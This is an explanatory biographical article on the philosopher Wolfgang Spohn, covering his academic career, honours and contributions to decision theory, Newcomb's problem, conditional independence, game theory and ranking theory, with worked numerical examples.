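# Wolfgang Spohn: his career and work, from Stegmüller's Munich seminar to Konstanz

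## Who is Wolfgang Spohn, and how did he get from Munich to Konstanz?

Wolfgang Spohn (born 1950 in Tübingen) is a German philosopher who works on rational belief and rational choice. His best-known achievement is ranking theory, a formal account of how firmly people believe things and how they should change their beliefs when they learn something new. He has also written on causation, decision theory and game theory since the 1970s. He held a chair at the University of Konstanz from 1996 to 2018 and is now professor emeritus there.

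Spohn calls himself "whole-heartedly a 20th and 21st century analytic philosopher" on his Konstanz page, *Wolfgang Spohn*. Analytic philosophy, a tradition strongest in English-speaking countries, works with clear concepts and explicit arguments and often uses tools from logic and mathematics. Much of his work is in the philosophy of science, the study of how sciences form concepts, test theories and explain. The German term, *Wissenschaftstheorie*, is broader because *Wissenschaft* includes history and literary studies as well as physics.

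### Stegmüller's seminar

Philosophy of science came late to postwar Germany. Spohn recounted its history in a 2017 lecture for the fiftieth anniversary of the Konstanz philosophy department, *Zur gegenwärtigen Lage der Wissenschaftstheorie* ("On the Present State of the Philosophy of Science"). The field developed in the United States in the 1950s, where exiles from Nazi Germany such as Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach helped to found the new centres. The German-speaking countries had lost their philosophers of science to emigration or murder, and nobody was left to continue their work. Spohn identified Munich and Erlangen as two places in Germany where the subject nevertheless became established, and acknowledged that he was leaving out some important names.

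The philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller founded the Seminar for Philosophy, Logic and Philosophy of Science in Munich in 1958. It was soon about as large as all of philosophy at Konstanz. In the 1960s it became the first place to offer logic and philosophy of science as a separate degree subject. This was partly a matter of academic politics, since Stegmüller felt surrounded by a Catholic clique, and Munich's other philosophers had neither competence in the new subject nor influence over it. Spohn called the separation a liberation that also had a drawback, because people could now argue that logic and philosophy of science were not really philosophy. Elsewhere in Germany that view softened from about 1985.

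Spohn arrived in Munich in October 1969, after studying mathematics in Stuttgart for a year. He majored in philosophy and minored in mathematics and Stegmüller's new subject.

In Erlangen, Paul Lorenzen and Wilhelm Kamlah founded what became the Erlangen School. Lorenzen, a constructivist, wanted to rebuild the language of science step by step from practices that anyone can follow, such as counting and measuring, and to use no term before it had been properly introduced. This was an original programme, whereas Spohn described his own teacher, Stegmüller, as "rather receptive", someone who mainly took up ideas from elsewhere. But Spohn thought originality carried the risk of a *Sonderweg*, a path nobody else follows, while Stegmüller's students found it easier to join the mainstream of analytic philosophy. Spohn's own record fits this description, since by 1977 he had published in English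 in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* and in *Erkenntnis*. He remembered that the two schools quarrelled, partly because they shared a language that made it possible. He was speaking as a philosopher from Munich in a department that Erlangen had shaped, and his friendly tone may owe something to the occasion.

### Probability, utility and the first posts

While still a student, Spohn joined a research project on the subjectivist foundations of probability theory. Stegmüller directed the project from October 1971 to May 1973, and the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, funded it. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects something. Two people who give rain tomorrow probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 may both be reasonable, as long as each person's own probabilities are consistent. For instance, the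 probabilities a person gives to rain and to no rain must add up to 1.

Such numbers matter for action because they enter into expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the simplest case, with possible states of the world s₁, s₂ and so on, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = P(s₁) · u(*a*, s₁) + P(s₂) · u(*a*, s₂) + …

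where P is the person's subjective probability and u the value that the person sets on the outcome. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry, and that leaving it at home is worth 0 and 10. With a 0.3 probability of rain, carrying it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. The umbrella comes along. Below a probability of 0.25 it stays at home.

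The theory applies even to people who never do this arithmetic consciously, because the numbers describe a pattern in their preferences. Nida-Rümelin (1987), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*, gives the standard criterion that a person's preferences among actions are consistent exactly when some probability function over events and some valuation of consequences give every preferred action the higher expected value. In the same book, Nida-Rümelin refers readers to Spohn's first book, of 1978, for a detailed critique of the rival versions of this theory.

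That book grew out of Spohn's doctoral thesis on the foundations of decision theory, for which Munich awarded him the doctorate in June 1976. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his first post as an assistant in the seminar to March of that year. He stayed for ten years, apart from one summer as a stand-in professor at Bielefeld in 1984. In June 1984, aged 34, he completed his habilitation, the second, post-doctoral thesis and examination that traditionally qualified a German scholar for a professorship. He never published the thesis, a 334-page theory of causality, as a book.

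After that he moved more often. He spent the academic year 1985–86 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Berlin and took up a tenured associate professorship at Regensburg in August 1986. In April 1991 he moved to a chair in philosophy of science at Bielefeld, and in April 1996 to a chair in philosophy and philosophy of science at Konstanz, where he stayed until he retired in September 2018. In 2000 he turned down a chair in Tübingen and a senior post at the University of California, San Diego.

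### Three chairs at Konstanz

The department that Spohn joined in 1996 had grown out of the Erlangen School, the rival to Stegmüller's. West Germany founded many universities in the 1960s and 1970s, and their new philosophy departments had no settled direction. Stegmüller had only his seminar, while the Erlangen philosophers, as Spohn put it, conquered whole universities. Friedrich Kambartel was the first professor of philosophy at Konstanz. Jürgen Mittelstraß followed, and people soon spoke of an Erlangen-Konstanz School. Albrecht Wellmer brought in the critical social theory of the Frankfurt School, which had a secondary role. Spohn insisted that the department could have developed differently.

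The titles of all three original chairs at Konstanz joined philosophy to philosophy of science, which no other German university did. The idea was that philosophy and the sciences belong together, so one chair should deal with the natural sciences, one with the social sciences and one with the humanities. This gave a small department a central place in the university. It also avoided the trouble that Stegmüller's separate subject had caused in Munich, since nobody at Konstanz could doubt that philosophy of science was philosophy. Spohn thought from the start that the arrangement was lopsided but its message brilliant. That message made him feel he was in the right place when Konstanz offered him a professorship.

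By the time of the anniversary lecture, the department had dropped the old titles, having redefined the three chairs in about 2015. Two were now for theoretical philosophy, one covering metaphysics, epistemology and logic and the other language and mind, and the third was for practical philosophy. Spohn joked that an ill-wisher might see the phrase "philosophy of science" vanish from the department's titles with his retirement. He added that this would be an exaggeration, because his colleague Thomas Müller continued to teach it. He defended the change as an honest admission of what the professors were already doing.

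Spohn was uneasy about the field as a whole. He complained that scientists had stopped listening to it, although by outward measures it was thriving. Nearly half of the DFG's research units in philosophy were in logic or philosophy of science, and two of the six philosophers who had won the Leibniz Prize, Germany's leading research award, worked in those areas.

Spohn argued that scientists had listened to philosophers from roughly 1955 to 1985 because they were unsure of their own methods. The strict positivism of the earlier twentieth century, which tied every respectable concept closely to observation, was breaking down in physics, psychology and economics at about the same time. Statisticians were divided between the classical school of Neyman and Pearson and the Bayesians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses. Philosophers were working on the same problems. As usual in philosophy,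 fierce debate clarified the problems but produced no agreed solution. Scientists settled for practical methods and carried on. Statisticians now use whichever method works better in each case. Psychologists and survey researchers ask people to rate things on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, which yields only an order, and then calculate averages as if the steps were equal. Spohn found large parts of the social sciences almost hostile to theory, and suspected that researchers ask only the questions their methods can answer.

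He also explained this geometrically, by noting that a circle's area grows with the square of its circumference. As the disciplines grew, there were more borders at which a philosopher might make contact, but their interiors grew faster and became harder to reach. The image of three chairs radiating into three great regions of learning had turned out to be "just a pretty picture".

It is hard to tell from the lecture how much of this is true. Spohn offered it as an impression, said he might be too pessimistic, and wondered whether scientists remembered the period as he did. His evidence came from a long career on interdisciplinary committees and a series of episodes at his own university. One episode struck him as a wake-up call: the Konstanz psychologists asked the university senate for a professorship in methods for intensive data, wanting help that computer scientists could give but philosophers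 could not.

He admitted that he had no remedy, but he saw one promising course, which was for philosophers of science to take up new methodological problems in place of the old. His examples were the analysis of very large data sets and machine learning. Philosophers of science had long studied how concepts and models are formed, and machine learning researchers were now building systems that form them, presumably in complete ignorance of that work.

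### Tübingen

In January 2019 Spohn became a senior professor at the University of Tübingen, in the city where he was born. He was a principal investigator in the university's research cluster "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science" and co-directed its Ethics & Philosophy Lab. One of his doctoral students there, Oliver Buchholz, finished a thesis in 2023 on explainable artificial intelligence, the attempt to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. In the same period Spohn worked on reflexive decision and game theory, for which the DFG granted him 500,000 euros in 2019.

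Spohn's Tübingen appointment ended in 2025, and as of 2026 he is an emeritus professor at Konstanz. His large project in these late years is a fourth book, *Reflexive Rationality*. He had 436 manuscript pages ready in early 2024.

### A journal, two research units and a handbook

In April 1988 Spohn became editor-in-chief of *Erkenntnis*, which Carnap and Reichenbach had edited in the 1930s as the journal of the logical empiricists. He ran it until November 2001, through volumes 29 to 55, and remained one of its editors afterwards. His fellow editors at the start included Stegmüller and Carl Hempel, an exile of Carnap's generation. He estimates that he wrote between 2,050 and 2,600 reviews and reports for journals, universities and funders from 1977 to 2023.

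In 1997 he became speaker of "Logic in Philosophy", the first research unit the DFG funded in philosophy. He led it jointly with the logician Peter Schroeder-Heister until 2000 and then alone until 2003. A second unit, "What If?", ran from 2012 to 2018 with about 3.9 million euros in funding. It studied counterfactual claims (statements about what would have happened if things had gone otherwise) and the thought experiments that depend on them. The group began with the meaning of such claims and their use in science, and added psychology and culture in its second phase.

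The largest of these ventures, "New Frameworks of Rationality", also involved psychologists. Spohn helped initiate this DFG programme of about 11 million euros, and the psychologist Markus Knauff coordinated it. In the *Handbook of Rationality* (MIT Press, 2021), Knauff and Spohn brought together research on how people ought to reason, mostly by philosophers, and research on how they do reason, mostly by psychologists.

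Spohn supervised several well-known philosophers, though not all of them were formally his students. Julian Nida-Rümelin, later a professor of philosophy and political theory in Munich, took his doctorate there in 1983. Spohn lists him among those he supervised, with the note "for Wolfgang Stegmüller". Nida-Rümelin names Stegmüller as his doctoral supervisor and thanks "Dr. Spohn" for many conversations and valuable criticism. The two accounts are consistent, since Spohn was then an assistant without a habilitation and the thesis carried the professor's name. Hans Rott also wrote his master's thesis (1985) and doctorate (1989) under Spohn's guidance on Stegmüller's behalf. His doctorate was on how theories change, a subject close to Spohn's own. He later held a chair at Regensburg and joined Spohn as an editor of *Erkenntnis*.

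Volker Halbach and Erik Olsson both joined Spohn's staff at Konstanz in 1997, when "Logic in Philosophy" began. Halbach worked on a project about coherence theories of knowledge, according to which beliefs support one another and need no foundation. He completed his habilitation at Konstanz in 2001, with a thesis on truth and meaning, and went on to Oxford. Olsson completed his in 2003, with a thesis on coherence and the truth of testimony, and became a professor at Lund in Sweden.

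### Honours

In 2002 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, elected Spohn to its section for philosophy of science. Its profile, *Professor Dr Wolfgang Spohn*, describes him mainly as the founder of ranking theory. It also calls him a forerunner of two ideas that others made famous. One is rationalizability, now a standard notion in game theory. The other is Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables are probabilistically independent given which others.

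His most prominent prize is the 2012 Lakatos Award, which he won for *The Laws of Belief*, his book on ranking theory. The London School of Economics (LSE) administers the £10,000 award, which recognises an outstanding contribution to the philosophy of science. LSE (2013) credited him with "the first full account of the dynamic laws of belief" and described how he had applied it to topics including laws of nature, causation and the basis of belief in experience. He gave the prize lecture, "Truth and Rationality", in London on 9 May 2013.

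Spohn was the first winner of the Lakatos Award from a university outside the English-speaking world, though LSE did not mention this when it announced the prize. Academia Europaea's *Wolfgang Spohn* (2015) calls him "the first non-Anglosaxon" to receive it, which is correct about where the winners worked but not about where they came from. Bas van Fraassen, who shared the first award in 1986, came from the Netherlands, and Hasok Chang, a winner in 2006, from South Korea. LSE's *Lakatos Award Lecture* gives a university for every winner from 2002 to 2010, and all of them are in the United States, Britain or New Zealand. LSE's *1995 Lakatos Award* names the winners of the first ten years without their universities, but they too held posts in the English-speaking world, as did the five who won between 1996 and 2001.

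In 2015 Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars, elected Spohn a member, and the Gesellschaft für Analytische Philosophie (GAP), the German society for analytic philosophy, gave him its Frege Prize. According to GAP's page *Awards*, the prize goes every three years to a German-speaking philosopher for outstanding achievements in analytic philosophy. Spohn had helped to found the society in 1990 and had been its vice-president from 2006 to 2012. Later prizes went to people who had worked with him. GAP's *Frege Award 2025* lists among the winners Martine Nida-Rümelin, who had worked on one of his research projects in the early 1990s. The 2025 prize went to Hannes Leitgeb, his fellow editor at *Erkenntnis*, and the society chose Halbach to give the speech in Leitgeb's honour.

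The University of Munich awarded Spohn an honorary doctorate in November 2023, forty-seven years after his first doctorate, and held the ceremony the following June. LMU Munich's *Celebration of the Honorary Doctorate of Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Spohn* (2024) cites only his "outstanding achievements and contributions to the faculty" as the reason. In his half-hour talk at the ceremony, he argued that the theory of rational choice, which many people regard as finished, is still open to dispute.

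## What did his Munich work say about decisions and games?

In Munich, Spohn worked on the foundations of decision theory and went from there to causation and games. His first book, *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* ("Foundations of Decision Theory", 1978), is a revised version of his 1976 thesis. He rewrote the section on causal independence and added new material, including the last chapter, which contains his treatment of Newcomb's problem.

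Spohn wanted to describe decisions in a way that includes the beliefs and desires that explain what a person does. He meant this to cover habits as well as deliberate choices. When he walked out of his house with a shopping bag and turned left, he relied on many beliefs he had never thought about, such as that the paving stones would not hit back as hard as he trod on them.

The American statistician Leonard Savage's decision model assigned probabilities to states of the world that the person cannot influence, and values to consequences. This suits the umbrella example, since carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. It is less suited to a student's decision about whether to study, because her chance of passing depends on that decision. Peter Fishburn allowed for such cases by giving each consequence a separate probability for each act. Richard Jeffrey went further and put acts, states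 and consequences into a single set of propositions, each with a probability and a value. Spohn built on Fishburn's model. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), he had already rejected Jeffrey's model, along with one by R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz, because both gave probabilities to the person's own acts.

### No probabilities for one's own options

Spohn held that a decision model must not contain, explicitly or implicitly, subjective probabilities for the acts the person is choosing among. It may contain probabilities for other people's acts or for the person's own past acts.

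One of his arguments concerns betting odds, which philosophers commonly use to measure subjective probability. Suppose a friend offers to pay Spohn 30 marks if he goes to see a certain film, provided that Spohn pays the friend if he doesn't go. Spohn would probably accept the bet and go. If the friend offered only 3 marks, he would refuse. The size of his own stake makes no difference, because he controls whether he has to pay it. So the odds he accepts don't show how likely he thought he was to go.

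He thought the real argument was that the probabilities people assign to their own acts have no effect on what they choose. People choose the act that seems best to them, given what they think it may lead to and how much they would like that. If the probability a woman assigns to her own act changes and everything else stays the same, she will make the same choice. An observer therefore cannot work out this probability from her choice and does not need it to explain the choice.

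The betting argument is the weaker of the two. A bet on one's own act changes the reasons for doing it, so betting is a poor way to measure the probabilities one assigns to one's own acts, but this does not prove that there are no such probabilities. Spohn cautiously concluded only that anyone who believes in them should explain how else they show themselves. Wlodek Rabinowicz, James Joyce and Alan Hájek have since argued that one can predict one's own choice while deliberating.

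The ban also covers probabilities that someone has implied without stating them. If the chance of an event B depends on whether the person does A, three numbers are enough to fix the probability of A:

P(A) = [P(B) − P(B | not A)] / [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)]

The upright bar means "given". Suppose the student gives herself a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.3 if she does not. If she also puts her overall chance of passing at 0.6, she implies that the probability she will study is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5. Under the ban, she may keep the two conditional probabilities but has to give up the overall one.

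In Jeffrey's model, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. This can give odd results. If doing A has a value of 20, not doing it has a value of −10, and the average of the two is 0, then A must have a probability of 1/3 and not-A a probability of 2/3, so the worse act is the more probable one. Spohn also considered a diner who prefers ice cream to fruit. A menu that offers "ice cream or fruit" is as good for this diner as one that offers only ice cream, but its average value in Jeffrey's model is lower. The average would be right if the restaurant rolled dice to decide who gets which dessert.

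Spohn accepted that people predict their own behaviour; he thought it very unlikely, for example, that he would wear shorts outdoors the following winter. He therefore distinguished a person's theoretical probabilities, Q, which cover everything including the person's own acts, from the practical probabilities, P, which guide the decision. In his example, a man thinks years ahead about going to an open-air pool at 2 p.m. on 17 July 1990. Given that he goes, the man thinks it more likely that the weather was fine at noon. But this connection does not help him when he has to decide at 1 p.m. that day, because going to the pool cannot improve the weather at noon.

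To get P from Q, Spohn kept the probability of each event given everything that came before it, including the person's earlier acts. He dropped the probabilities of the acts themselves. For an event B at time t, an earlier history A, acts F up to t and later acts G, the rule is

P(B | A), if the person does F and G = Q(B | A and F).

The later acts G do not appear on the right-hand side, so they do not affect the practical probability of B. Spohn admitted that the construction had gaps. For instance, P and Q can stop matching when the person learns something new.

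### Newcomb's problem

In the last chapter Spohn applied this rule to a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick had published in 1969 and credited to William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the closed box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The person knows all this. Spohn's version used urns and German marks.

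| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that, whichever choice the person makes, there is a 99% probability that the predictor foresaw it. The expected amounts are then

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

This calculation favours one-boxing. It follows evidential decision theory, the view that we should judge an action by how good the news would be if we learned we had done it. According to causal decision theory, we should judge an action by what it would bring about, and taking the second box cannot change what is in the first. If q is the probability that the million is already there, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

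Nozick illustrated the case for each choice. Everyone who took only the closed box got a million, and those who took both boxes got a thousand. But a friend who could see into the closed box from behind would hope that the person choosing took both, whatever the closed box contained.

Changing the predictor's accuracy can make either position harder to defend. If the predictor is right only 51% of the time, the evidential calculation still favors taking one box, by 510,000 to 491,000, even though Spohn thought any reasonably intelligent person could learn to predict that well. If the predictor is infallible, two-boxing takes some courage. Nozick changed sides in that case, but Spohn called himself an uncompromising supporter of taking both boxes and said he would do so in principle even for a ten-pfennig coin. In real life, he added, he might take only the closed box because he would suspect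 a trick.

Nozick saw a conflict between two principles: maximising expected value, and choosing an option that is better whatever the circumstances. He applied one or the other depending on the type of case. Spohn disliked splitting decision theory into separate rules. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had a single rule, which replaced the probability of an outcome *given* an act with the probability that the outcome *would* follow *if* the person did the act. Their rule required an agreed logic of "would" statements and a theory of their probabilities, and Spohn thought this was too much to require. He kept the usual formula for expected utility and changed only the probabilities that go into it. Since the prediction comes before the choice, its practical probability must be the same for both options, so two-boxing has the higher expected utility.

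The ban on act probabilities does not by itself lead to this result. If a person puts the probability of the million at 0.99 given one-boxing, 0.01 given two-boxing and 0.5 overall, she implies a 0.5 probability of one-boxing, which breaks the ban. But she can comply by giving up the overall figure, and then she will take one box. Spohn needed the further premise that people can always judge the past independently of what they are about to do. He found this obvious, and thought that anyone who rejected it came close to believing that one can still influence the past. A one-boxer can reply that a choice may be evidence about the past without influencing it. The argument therefore depends mostly on a premise that someone inclined to one-box has little reason to accept. Spohn said he was less interested in converting anyone than in finding a coherent theory for each side.

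He defended two-boxing for decades before he changed his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he dates his account of causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem to 1976 and remarks in a footnote that it "was neglected". The date fits the thesis better than it fits the discussion of Newcomb's problem, which he added for the book. By then he also knew a 1976 version of Gibbard and Harper's paper, which he praised. He was one of the early causal decision theorists and had his own method. The neglect is easy to understand, since the book was in German and Gibbard and Harper published in English in the same year. The University of Konstanz now lists the book as out of print but offers a free copy.

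His stronger claim to priority concerns the method. Spohn describes his account as very close to one that Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour published in 1994. He also equates his decision diagrams with what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls "mutilated graphs", causal diagrams without the arrows that lead into an act. The 1978 rule for getting P from Q likewise removes whatever influences the act and keeps the act's effects.

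### Independence, causes and Bayesian networks

To decide which influences to keep, Spohn needed an account of how causes show up in probabilities. He developed one in the book and then in English in *Stochastic Independence, Causal Independence, and Shieldability* (1980), taking up earlier work by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Two factors are stochastically independent if learning about one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are independent *given* a third factor if this holds once the third is known:

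P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Spohn used invented examples to explain how probabilities can mislead people about causes. In one, 70% of children with a strict upbringing regularly read Mickey Mouse comics, against 50% of other children. The apparent influence of the upbringing is spurious, and arises because parents who were once fans of the comics are more often strict. Among children of former fans, 90% read the comics regularly, and among the rest 45% do, whether or not their upbringing was strict.

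In another example, people born between 1943 and 1953 are unusually likely to call the Rolling Stones the greatest rock band on earth. Among people who love the latest album, about 80% say so regardless of age. Date of birth does influence the opinion, but only indirectly, and enthusiasm for the album "screens off" that influence. The arithmetic has the same structure as in the comics example. Only the order in time differs, since the parents' taste came before the upbringing, while the enthusiasm came after the birth.

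Probabilities can also hide an influence. Suppose psychoanalysis shortens neuroses in poor patients and lengthens them in rich ones. The two effects may cancel out, so that psychoanalysis seems to make no difference to how long a neurosis lasts. Spohn thought philosophers had paid too little attention to such cases.

Any of these conclusions may change when another factor is considered, so Spohn took all the earlier factors into account at once. On his definition, Y depends directly on an earlier factor X if the two remain dependent given every other factor before Y. Whether Y depends directly on X is thus relative to the set of factors someone has chosen to consider.

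The 1980 paper also contains the general laws on which this rests. With "X ⊥ Y | Z" for "X is independent of Y given Z", the main ones are:

- If X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z.
- If X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ Y | {Z, W}.
- If X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | {Y, Z}, then X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z.
- If X ⊥ Y | {W, Z} and X ⊥ W | {Y, Z}, then X ⊥ {Y, W} | Z, as long as no possible combination of values has probability zero.

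Some plausible laws are missing because they are false. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, whether they match is independent of each coin's result on its own, but the two results together determine it.

In *On the Properties of Conditional Independence*, Spohn recalls that his 1978 manuscript claimed that his list of laws was complete, which he had tried for half a year to prove. The referee, who turned out to be Suppes, wrote that the claim was "almost surely incorrect", and Spohn cut it. Pearl and Azaria Paz made the same conjecture in 1985. The conjecture was false, as Suppes had thought, but it took about ten years for anyone to prove that. A smaller conjecture of Spohn's, about independence without a third factor, turned out to be true.

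Pearl and his colleagues used these laws in the theory of Bayesian networks, whose arrows between variables record such independencies. A full table of probabilities for twenty yes-or-no variables needs more than a million numbers, but a network in which each variable has arrows from at most two others needs no more than eighty.

The Leopoldina's description of Spohn as a forerunner of these networks is fair if it refers to the laws and to his definition of direct dependence, which amounts to a rule for drawing the arrows. He had published both five years before Pearl and Paz's paper, though the British statistician Philip Dawid published much the same laws in 1979. Spohn credits the group around Pearl with most of the later results and praises Pearl's 1988 book for showing what independence can do. In *Bayesian Nets Are All There Is To Causal Dependence*, he writes that his theory of causation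 and that of Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines "look almost the same" but rest on quite different ideas.

### Making sense of game theory

Game theory deals with decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982), Spohn complained that its standard accounts were confused about rationality. Textbooks treated decision theory as the special case of game theory with only one player, and Spohn wanted to reverse this. In his view, other people are part of the outside world to a player, and a rational player forms probabilities about what they will do and maximises expected utility as usual. Game theory begins when players also think of one another as rational.

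The standard solution was the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. One argument for it is that if a theory recommends one strategy to each player and everybody knows the theory, nobody should have a reason to depart from it. Spohn replied that this shows only that if a theory singles out one strategy for each player, those strategies must form an equilibrium, and perhaps no theory can single out just one for each.

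He also rejected the maximin rule, under which players choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Game theorists applied it to payoffs that were often already expected utilities, so they used two different rules within one decision without explaining why. He did not accept that a rational player might need to choose at random either, since a mixture of two options cannot be better than both.

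What can players work out if they know only that everyone is rational and what everyone wants? Spohn's two players are Charlie and Lucy. In this cut-down version of one of his games, Lucy pays Charlie the amount shown:

| | Lucy: left | Lucy: middle | Lucy: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charlie: top** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Charlie: centre** | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| **Charlie: bottom** | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Charlie will never play bottom, because top always pays him more. Lucy knows this and will not play right, because with bottom ruled out, left always costs her less. Charlie can foresee that, so he rules out centre and plays top. Lucy follows his reasoning, so she plays left and pays 4.

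This is very close to rationalizability, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced independently of each other in 1984. A strategy is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' remaining strategies. Spohn had the central idea two years earlier and pointed out that the method stops when each remaining option is best on some belief. But he gave this result no name and treated it as a disappointment. In a game with the rows (2, 3, 3), (1, 0, 4) and (1, 4, 0), the method removes nothing, although there is only one equilibrium. Bernheim and Pearce, by contrast, accepted that rationality may leave several strategies open and made a general theory of it. Spohn himself wrote in 1982 that neither his position nor his arguments were new, "though some twists may be".

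He then asked what would justify equilibrium, and answered that each player must also know the other's probabilities. If Charlie knows that Lucy is rational, what she wants and what she expects him to do, he will give a positive probability only to acts that are best for her given her expectations. The same holds for Lucy. Their beliefs about each other then form an equilibrium, even though neither chooses at random. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, each thinks the other equally likely to show heads or tails. Spohn was "a bit ashamed" of how trivial the proof was. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger published a similar result in 1995, which became a standard reference.

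The difficulty is explaining how players could come to know each other's probabilities. John Harsanyi, who also started from subjective probabilities, held that the payoffs determine what rational players should expect of one another. Spohn thought this "basically wrong", because beliefs are rational only in relation to evidence, and a single game does not supply enough of it. He looked for that evidence in experience. Suppose Charlie and Lucy repeatedly play a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and each learns from how often the other has made each choice. If the game has only one equilibrium, their play approaches it. Spohn conceded that the result hardly extended beyond such games. It also left out what he considered distinctive of game theory, since these players treat each other like irregular dice and never consider what the other is thinking.

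## What is ranking theory, and what did he use it for?

Ranking theory grew out of Spohn's work on causation. By 1980 he had an account of causes that make their effects more probable, but no equally detailed account of deterministic causes, which settle whether their effects happen. In *Précis von The Laws of Belief* (2014), a German summary of his main book, Spohn recalls that he wanted such an account so that there would again be one theory of causation.

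The American philosopher David Lewis explained causation through counterfactuals. Roughly, a short circuit caused a fire if there would have been no fire without it, and Lewis judged such claims by comparing how similar other possible worlds are to the actual one. Spohn thought conditional belief, or what a person would believe on learning something, was easier to understand than similarity between worlds. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had the best account of conditional belief, but Spohn considered it incomplete. He struggled for months to complete it before finding the solution in April 1982.

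Spohn worked out ranking theory in *Eine Theorie der Kausalität* ("A Theory of Causality"), his habilitation thesis, submitted in October 1983. Most readers met the theory in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988), his most quoted paper, for which Academia Europaea listed 895 Google Scholar entries in 2015. The ordinals in that paper's title are numbers that continue past infinity. Spohn later used only whole numbers, and he took the name "ranking" from the computer scientists Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl, who had used it in 1992. He gave the full account in *The Laws of Belief* (2012), a book of some 600 pages that won him the Lakatos Award.

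### How ranks work

A ranking function gives every possibility a whole number, its rank, which measures how firmly a person disbelieves it. At least one possibility has rank 0, which means that the person does not disbelieve it at all. A proposition such as "the bird flies" is true in some possibilities and false in others. Its rank is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. Writing κ for the rank, this gives

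κ(A or B) = the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B).

A person believes A when κ(not-A) is above 0. If A and not-A both have rank 0, the person has no opinion.

Suppose a woman hears that there is a bird behind a fence, and has these ranks:

| | Flies | Does not fly |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a penguin** | 0 | 1 |
| **Penguin** | 4 | 2 |

"It does not fly" has rank 1, the smaller of 1 and 2, so she believes that it flies. "It is a penguin" has rank 2, so she believes a little more firmly that it is not a penguin.

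The rank of B *given* A is

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

Given that the bird is a penguin, flying has rank 4 − 2 = 2 and not flying has rank 2 − 2 = 0. So she already believes that if it is a penguin, it does not fly. Spohn regards the definition of conditional ranks as the decisive innovation, and acknowledges that the economist G. L. S. Shackle and others had used the rest of the structure before him.

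Now someone tells her that the bird is a penguin. How far she should change her mind depends on how much she trusts the speaker, so the updating rule needs a number *n* for the firmness with which she comes to believe the new information A:

- In possibilities where A is true, subtract κ(A) from the old rank.
- In possibilities where A is false, subtract κ(not-A) and add *n*.

If she learns with firmness 1 that it is a penguin, the penguin ranks fall by 2 and the others rise by 1:

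| | Flies | Does not fly |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a penguin** | 1 | 2 |
| **Penguin** | 2 | 0 |

She now believes that the bird is a penguin and does not fly. The gap within each row stays the same, because she has learned that the bird is a penguin but nothing about which kinds of bird fly.

Once conditional ranks are defined, the law for "or" amounts to requiring that nobody believe both B and not-B given the same A. Spohn writes that anyone who accepts this consistency requirement must accept all of ranking theory. That slightly overstates the case, since the definition of conditional ranks requires numbers that can be subtracted, and a person could accept the consistency requirement without accepting such numbers.

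### Changing one's mind more than once

The standard theory of belief revision dates from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. It describes a person by a set of beliefs, ordered by how reluctant the person is to give up each one. When new information contradicts the old beliefs, the person gives up the ones they are least reluctant to lose.

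Franz Huber, in *Ranking Theory*, illustrates the gap in AGM with a woman called Sophia. She expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and she thinks weather forecasts are never wrong. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days, so she gives up her belief about Wednesday, the least firm of the three. But Tuesday is sunny, so either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always right. AGM doesn't determine which she should believe, because it specifies what she should believe after the first change but not how firmly she should hold each belief.

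Spohn first tried to fill the gap with orderings alone. One option was to put every possibility that fits the new information ahead of every possibility that does not. In the bird example, even a flying penguin would then be more plausible than a flying non-penguin, so the woman would treat a passing remark as nearly certain. The other option was to move only the most plausible possibility that fits, here the non-flying penguin, to the top. If she then hears that the bird is not a penguin, the flying non-penguin returns to the top, but the non-flying penguin stays ahead of the non-flying non-penguin, even though it was less plausible at the start.

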